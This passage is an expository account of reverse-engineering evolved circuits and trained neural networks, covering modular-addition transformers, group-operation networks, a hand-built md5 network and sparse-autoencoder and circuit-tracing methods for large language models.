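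Thompson and Layzell could still assess whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. The search had tested each candidate for only five seconds, and a system with feedback can run normally for a long time before its behaviour suddenly changes. In this circuit, every high half of the input wave forced the logic back into the same fixed state, so irregularities in the loops could not build up. They concluded that long-term misbehaviour of this kind was very unlikely. The argument is convincing for the loops, but it applies less to ageing of the chip or to the unidentified effect, which must survive the reset to carry information about the length of the pulse.

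Another experiment at Sussex shows that part of a mechanism can lie outside the artifact. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, deliberately without using capacitors. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, so nobody could have explained it from the board alone. The signals happened to look steady during the two-millisecond test.

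### Systems without separate functional parts

Thompson and Layzell argued that an evolved system may have no clear functional decomposition. In their sense, a functional decomposition divides a system into functional parts that are fairly independent, so that their influence on one another depends on what each part does and hardly at all on how it physically does it. Human designs usually have one because people need it. According to Thompson, designers break a system into parts they can understand individually, restrict the interactions between those parts, and repeat this at higher levels. An evolutionary search does not need such a decomposition because it changes the whole circuit and measures the result.

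If a circuit has no parts with distinct roles, asking what each part does is the wrong question. Thompson and Layzell proposed asking precise questions about the circuit's behaviour instead, such as whether it could fail after running for a long time. They pointed out that the mathematics of dynamical systems can describe how a system changes over time without assigning roles to its parts.

Their own case supports a moderate version of the claim. They could describe the roles of parts B and C, but those roles depended on nanosecond delays in the connections. Cells outside the signal path helped set these delays, which were not a property of any component in the diagram. Inman Harvey, a colleague of Thompson's, went further and told Discover magazine that people cannot analyse how evolved robots work. The 1999 analysis suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for a circuit of 32 cells.

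### Trained networks compared with the evolved circuit

Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The same is true of Thompson's circuit, since nobody chose its details either. Although gradient descent calculates how to change each weight and Thompson's program flipped bits at random, both usually reward behaviour regardless of how tidy the mechanism is.

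The two are much less alike as objects of study. A network's weights, architecture and rules of arithmetic fully specify what it computes. Researchers can record any activation without disturbing the others, and can repeat a run exactly if they use the same arithmetic in the same order. A network has no equivalent of the circuit's grey cells, because a neuron with no path to the output cannot affect the output.

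Copying a configuration from one chip to another does not guarantee the same behavior. Thompson's circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same model. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. The manufacturer had long since discontinued Thompson's chip, and research of this kind resumed only after others had reverse engineered the configuration format of a newer chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes another tone discriminator, evolved on that newer model.

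The rules of arithmetic can matter too. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a digit classifier whose neurons only compute weighted sums, without applying a function such as σ afterwards. In exact arithmetic, several layers of such neurons can do no more than one. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the software rounded anything smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ to zero. Let m be the smallest positive number it kept. Then (2.5m − 1.6m) + m equals m, because 0.9m rounds to zero, while 2.5m + (−1.6m + m) equals 2.5m, because −0.6m rounds to zero.

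An evolutionary search found weights that exploited this rounding and classified 96.7% of new digits correctly, compared with 92% after ordinary training. Ordinary training calculates its corrections from idealised mathematics, which leaves out the rounding. The researchers had to deliberately keep the activations extremely small, so most networks probably don't rely on the effect. Anyone who analysed this network as idealised mathematics would still get it wrong, much as the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit was misleading. But here the rounding rule is documented, so a simulation can include it.

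A network may not have separate functional parts, even when researchers have exact access to it. Thompson and Layzell doubted whether their circuit had such parts because of the way it had arisen, and the same doubt applies to trained networks. The architecture does impose some order. In the digit network, for example, values only pass forward from layer to layer. But nothing requires each neuron, or any particular group of neurons, to have its own role, so researchers who look for parts in language models have to establish that the parts exist.

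## Small neural networks whose algorithm has been worked out

The most complete explanations of trained networks are of small ones that do arithmetic. Researchers know the correct output for every possible input to such a network, and there are few enough inputs to test them all. They have still disagreed for years about how some of these networks work.

### Adding modulo 113

The best-known example adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

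For each input, the network looks up a list of 128 numbers, the input's embedding. An attention layer combines the embeddings, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. Each neuron computes a weighted total of its inputs and outputs that total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The last step produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

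The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the other pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. By then the weights had to contain some general method of addition, which the team set out to find.

### Waves in the weights

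Tom Lieberum, one of the team, found the first clue when he noticed that values inside the network rose and fell regularly as an input went from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, showed which frequencies were present. A wave of frequency 14, for example, completes 14 cycles in 113 steps. A list of 113 random numbers would contain all 56 frequencies, but the embeddings contained only six to any noticeable degree. Later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

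Neel Nanda then worked out from the weights how a network could add with waves. Each frequency places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A sum above 112 simply goes round the circle again, which takes care of the remainder. The network has the cosines and sines rather than the angles, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

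cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The clock face gives an easy example. An hour is 30 degrees, so ten o'clock is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and five o'clock is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.866, sine 0.5). For their sum,

cosine = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

Only 90 degrees has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, and 90 degrees is three o'clock.

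To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for any other. On the clock face, if the correct answer is three o'clock, two and four o'clock score 0.87 and nine o'clock scores −1.

A single frequency would give some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 37, a score of 1, but it gives 45 a score of 0.998. The two answers are eight apart, and 8 × 14 is 112, just one short of the 113 steps in a full circle. The other frequencies separate them. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, 45 scores 1.4 and 38 scores about −2.

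### Removing frequencies

A pattern in the weights might be irrelevant to the answers, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is the network's error, taking its confidence into account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm. They also tested larger changes:

| Change | Loss |
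|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of the 512 neurons replaced by formulas in sines and cosines | 3% higher |
| Everything but the five frequencies removed from the scores | 70% lower |
| Only ten combinations of neurons kept, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | 50% lower |
| Those ten combinations removed | 5.27, worse than guessing |

The network did better without the parts that the explanation left out, which suggests they were leftovers. The remaining 79 neurons fitted a single-frequency formula less well. The team also made most of its replacements one component at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues point out in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) that this does not show whether small errors add up from step to step.

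The same ablations explained the sudden improvement. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the five frequencies increasingly worsened the answers on the training pairs, while accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. The general method was therefore forming long before it affected the test results. Training also shrank all the weights a little at every step, which eventually removed the memorised answers.

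### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities above require multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, so it could not multiply their values. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

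They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock. The networks with fixed attention used another algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the positions of the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint between ten and five lies at 225 degrees, and the midpoint between one and two lies at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to three on a clock, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to three lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite slices if the circle is pictured as a pizza. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily.

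The Pizza algorithm cannot tell apart pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoints all fall on the centre of the circle. On a clock face, for example, one and seven are opposite each other, and so are two and eight, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are eight and ten. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network needs several circles to compensate.

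This weakness helped to identify the algorithm. The Pizza should produce scores of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the first factor shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle. When the researchers isolated one circle in a network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three.

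Circles in the embeddings were therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the paper's criterion for circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the paper left most of the analysis of these networks for later.

### Two algorithms or one?

In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same general procedure in two ways. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Many numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 or a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. A prime such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, as 91 can into 7 and 13, but each frequency still narrows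 the answer down to some candidates, as with 37 and 45 above, and a few frequencies together identify it. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts in several types of network fitted this well.

Later that year, much of the same team published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and studied all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one by one. Before the ReLU step, the values in both networks formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. In both, the neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, supposedly a distinguishing feature of the Pizza. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in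 theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

If they are right, the 2023 account of the modulo 113 network is wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. Its ablations could easily have failed to reveal this, because both algorithms use the same circles and produce very similar scores. The ablations are much better evidence for the five frequencies and the final scoring step. The two kinds of network still differ greatly in how much their final scores depend on the distance between the inputs, so the dispute is partly about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

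More recent work looks at how the method develops. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from training to the finished model. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies networks without attention, whose input weights resemble square waves more than smooth ones. Some of them had so many wrong answers in their training data that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the phase of each wave (its starting point in the cycle) and used these phases to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The result shows that the weights contained much of the needed structure, but the original networks evidently didn't use it well, since they got almost every sum wrong.

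### Multiplication in the wrong order

Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime looked much harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that they used all frequencies about equally, but it did not attempt a full interpretation.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the earlier analysis, which looked for waves with the numbers in their usual order. That order suits addition. But every number from 1 to 112 is also a power of 3 modulo 113, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the researchers analysed the embeddings in terms of these exponents, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

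Similarly, the Lorenz key looked random to Tutte when he wrote it in rows of 575 but showed a pattern in rows of 574. In both cases the data had structure, and failing to find it was weak evidence that there was none until someone had tried the right arrangement.

### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for one algorithm that covers many groups. Their main example was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

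They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and combines rearrangements by multiplying their matrices. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation. The Clock is a special case of this method, because in modular addition the matrices are rotations. The main network seemed to use two representations. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. When they removed the products of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

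Then they trained the same network 50 times from different random starting weights. The runs differed in which representations they ended up with and how many. The team concluded that networks share a general algorithm but vary in the details, so taking one network apart is not enough to know how the others work.

Other researchers soon disputed the general algorithm as well. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple even-or-odd case. They noticed that one neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a block of rearrangements that share some feature, such as moving the object in place 5 to the same new place. The rearrangements of five objects have only 156 subgroups that could produce such blocks, so a program could test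 every neuron against all of them. Over 99% of neurons in 228 networks showed at least some of this grouping, most of them almost perfectly.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on whether it moves the object to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those places it would move an object from to reach place 1. The contributions cancel only when the two places match. For example, if the first rearrangement moves the object to place 2 and the second moves it from there to place 1, the contributions are −2 and 2. ReLU also turns negative totals into 0, so other neurons with the signs reversed must detect the remaining mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair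 of starting and ending places, identify the whole rearrangement.

The team tested this by altering the networks. Reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to every mismatch, lowered the loss, a result the matrix explanation had not predicted.

### What both explanations missed

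Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. In the main example, the 4 × 4 matrices reorder five evenly spaced vectors, just as a rearrangement reorders five objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. Its values therefore both come from the matrices and are the same for all rearrangements that move one of its vectors to the same place.

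This also explained why networks in the first study learned one of the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices far more often than the other. The more common one needs five vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons, whereas the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, many of which turned out to deviate from the explanation. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, though its translation into a program may have been too pessimistic. A stronger objection is that the earlier interventions gave similar results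 when the team repeated them on a network that this explanation could not fit, so an explanation can apparently pass such tests and still be wrong.

Even for these small networks, the best explanation in 2024 covered about half of them. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, have since calculated where the embeddings will end up from the task alone, before training. For rearrangements of five objects, their theory predicts either of two equally suitable regions, each with 16 of the 120 possible dimensions. In ordinary training, a median of 90.5% of the embedding ended up in such a region.

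They also tested the prediction by restricting the embeddings. Networks confined to the predicted region from the start mastered the task after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. When the embeddings showed only whether each rearrangement was even or odd, 60 answers remained possible for every question, so no network could average better than one in sixty, and none did. A prediction made before training is harder to fit to the evidence afterwards than a description of a finished network. But this prediction is about what the embeddings contain, and much of the explanation of individual neurons still comes from the earlier work.

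### A network with an author

Researchers couldn't settle any of these disputes by asking a designer, because the networks had none. The trading firm Jane Street published a network that did have a designer, as a puzzle, and let anyone download all its weights. The network took in text and output 0 for almost every input, and solvers had to work out what it did. The firm's account follows a university student named Alex.

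All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could tell immediately that someone had built the network by hand. He could also read the last two layers. They compared 16 values with 16 stored numbers, using the expression

ReLU(v − x + 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x − 1),

which is 1 if the value v equals the stored number x and 0 for any other whole number. The network output 1 only if all 16 matched.

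That left about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex spent hours tracing which neurons depended on which, looking for sub-networks he could understand, and found none. He then had a solver search for an input that would produce a 1, which would give him the answer without his having to understand the network. Many neurons only passed a value along, so he merged these and removed other redundancies, which cut the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000. The solver still didn't finish. Another type of solver ran for a day, reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and got no further.

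So Alex considered what the puzzle's designer would have chosen. The puzzle had to be solvable, but an interesting one would not be solvable by brute computing power. He therefore suspected a hash function, which turns a text into a fixed-length number and is very hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated a 48-layer pattern exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions work in 32 blocks, and learned that nearly all do. He then entered some text into the network, calculated several hashes of it separately, and found that the one from md5, a well-known hash function, matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

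Once Alex recognised md5, he knew what the network was for and could trace its computation. He used a program to record the values of each variable in an ordinary version of md5 and search the network for neurons with the same values. This identified the parts he couldn't find by following connections.

A match on a few texts did not prove that the network always computed md5, and for texts of more than 32 characters its result was wrong. Alex took two days to trace the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of a long text incorrectly. He thought the error might be the key to the puzzle and wrote to Jane Street, who told him it was an accident. The stored numbers were the md5 hash of two English words, which he found by trying combinations from a larger word list than he had used before.

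Alex and the researchers who studied trained networks all got further once they recognised existing mathematics, whether md5, trigonometric identities or subgroups. Alex could also reason about what his network's designer wanted, as Rejewski had with Enigma's entry drum, and ask whether an oddity was deliberate. A trained network can give wrong answers, but nobody planned its mechanism, so an oddity in it can't be a departure from a plan.

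Knowing how a designer would implement modular addition would also have been little help in understanding the modulo 113 network. The md5 function includes modular addition, and Jane Street's designer implemented it with about 20 layers that carry digits, much as an adder on a chip does. Training gave the modulo 113 network a method based on circles instead.

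## Finding the parts of a large language model

About 70 types of logic gate were enough to describe the Mifare Classic chip, and researchers needed only one example of each type to find the other gates of that type. A large language model has no such catalogue of parts, because training gives every neuron its own weights, and recognising one neuron doesn't help researchers find the next. They also can't look for familiar mathematics in most of what a language model does, because nobody has a formula for the next word of a text.

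### Neurons, attention heads and layers

The architecture divides a language model into components. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each contains several attention heads working in parallel. The other layers consist of neurons and process each token separately. Each token has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, and both kinds of layer add their results to it.

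Whole layers and attention heads are too coarse to serve as parts because they play many unrelated roles in different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. They are a little like one-centimetre cubes sawn from a kitchen timer, each of which could contain pieces of several mechanisms.

Single neurons are small enough to be the parts, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to at least two unrelated concepts and influence what the model does with both. The activation of a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which concept is present, and the same outgoing weights have to serve both. By contrast, under the criteria in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, a neuron stands for blue if it is highly active whenever the word "blue" comes up and almost inactive otherwise, and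 if raising its activation makes the model write about blue things. Some neurons in image classifiers clearly detect one thing, such as a curve, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in language models.

### Three colours in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in its activations and letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose two neurons have to represent amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. With one neuron per colour, there would be no room for the third. Instead, each colour gets a direction, 120 degrees from the other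 two:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. Pure green, for example, sets the first neuron to −0.5 and the second to about 0.87. The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic.

To read a colour back, one multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that colour's direction and adds the results. For pure red, this gives 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions overlap. ReLU sets both to 0, leaving only red. If red and green are both at full strength, the readings are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so ReLU removes blue but leaves red and green at half strength.

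The scheme fails when all three colours can be present. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activations (1/3, 0), so no later part of the network can distinguish them. But if at most two colours occur together, each pair of activations corresponds to only one mixture. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. Language is plausibly sparse in this way, since any given city or chess opening comes up in few sentences.

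Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

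For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can also occur when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, in a layer of two neurons, features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and few are present at once, researchers may be able to find the directions from the activations alone. To do this, they train a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe the standard version.

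1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place, such as the output of a particular layer. Each token yields a list of numbers, h.

2. An encoder turns h into a longer list, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are trained weights and biases. The new list is often four to eight times as long, and training pushes almost all of its entries to zero.

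3. A decoder holds one direction for every entry of z. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds them up, which gives ĥ, an attempt to rebuild h.

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

averaged over all the recorded activations.

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalizes the entries of z, and the constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The decoder's directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions, without setting any more entries to zero.

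The colour example shows how the penalty helps. A decoder with the directions right, left, up and down could also rebuild pure green exactly, but it would need two nonzero entries, 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A decoder with the green direction needs only one nonzero entry, 1. If the data contain many pure colours, training therefore favours the three colour directions, even without colour labels.

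The result is a dictionary of unnamed directions. To name one, researchers or another language model read the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Researchers can then raise or lower its activity and watch how the model's output changes. They generally call these directions "features", which presumes that each corresponds to something the network itself represents.

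The penalty also makes entries smaller than they should be, so some newer versions drop it and keep only the k largest entries. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, the penalty may also leave 10 to 50% of the entries almost never active.

### Replacing the neurons

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place but not how the model computed them. To describe the computation, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders, which take the input of a layer of neurons and predict its output through a sparse list of features. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the neurons. In the team's cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and all later layers. The largest version for an experimental 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The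 largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Replacing all the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model". The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The team had left out cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy continuations did not inflate the figure. Small errors in one layer feed into the next and build up.

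To study a single prompt, the team therefore corrected the replacement model. At every layer and token, they added whatever the features had not reproduced, and they fixed the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the original model's values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

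The team then drew an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which appear as "error nodes". The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the weight between the two. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of them and sacrifices about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group related features by hand.

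### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both led to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

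The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model, using groups of features they had already chosen and labelled. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals.

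Then they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to name California's capital. It is weaker evidence about how much the shortcut normally contributes. The team also pushed suppressed features below zero, which is a stronger intervention than ordinary ablation, where features are just switched off.

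### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This is their own judgement, which they call difficult to quantify precisely. The other published figures measure different things:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
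| Error in rebuilding the outputs of the neuron layers | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Error in rebuilding the outputs of the neuron layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Next tokens on which the uncorrected replacement model disagrees | 18-layer model | 50% |
| Influence on the output that comes from error nodes, in one example graph | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

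Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* against treating such figures as estimates of a single unexplained fraction. A small error in the activations can still hide the step that matters. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

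The method also takes the attention patterns as given, but the important computation sometimes happens in attention. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A replacement model could match the original's activations perfectly and still use a different mechanism. When the model completes an analogy about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version shows this in fewer steps, which is easier to read but may misrepresent the original model. A graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another predicted the effect of ablating the first feature fairly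 well (a rank correlation of 0.72). When the team changed activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that.

Anthropic has released software that draws these graphs for models with downloadable weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. In this task, the small language model GPT-2 has to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire found relevant features, several of which respond to large or increasing numbers in ordinary text. But one of the most influential promoted high numbers almost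 regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire measured each feature in isolation, however, and notes that several together may make the comparison that one neuron makes by itself. In that case the features divide up the same computation differently, but not obviously better for this task.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

The number of gate types in the Mifare Classic chip does not depend on the microscope used to examine it. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder, however, choose how many entries its dictionary has, and that choice affects which features they find.

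In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several. This can be an improvement, as when a feature for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the new features may also be narrower than researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during". They found features active on some of the prompts but none active on all of them, and features became less general as the dictionary grew.

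A related fault is absorption. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. The penalty encourages this because one active entry then replaces two. Anyone using the general feature to find words that start with S would miss "short" without knowing it.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different starting values, often fewer than half the features stay the same, although common and clear ones tend to return. The autoencoder's design doesn't guarantee a unique set of features, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one valid approximation rather than the network's true features.

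A larger dictionary does rebuild activations more accurately, but with diminishing returns. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It puts the unexplained share of the variation in the activations at

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of entries. By this formula, going from 16,000 entries to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind would get below about 19%. That last figure is an extrapolation, and a different method might do better.

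Another result raises doubts about a common test of features, in which a language model describes a feature in words and researchers measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay random or close to random. These scored 0.87 on the test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on one test of editing the model's behaviour. Training still adjusted the other parts of these autoencoders, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. In another experiment, on controlling a known network circuit, random directions did much worse than trained ones. Still, a feature isn't necessarily a part of the network just because it is easy to describe.

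### Simpler methods often work better

Researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks, such as detecting from the activations whether a text has some property. The usual tool for this is logistic regression, which amounts to training a single artificial neuron on labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding detectors built from autoencoder features to a set of standard ones made the results slightly worse. This is unsurprising, according to the paper, when there are plenty of balanced examples. But Shi and colleagues report that the autoencoder detectors also did worse than logistic regression on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data.

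The other task is steering, which means making a model write about a chosen topic. The AxBench benchmark scores each steered text for fluency, following the instruction and including the topic. In the results published with it in 2025, sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked much better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the earlier comparison underrated autoencoders, partly because the features were poorly labelled. They found better labels using users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each feature. Steering then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small number of extra weights, but still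 did worse than prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

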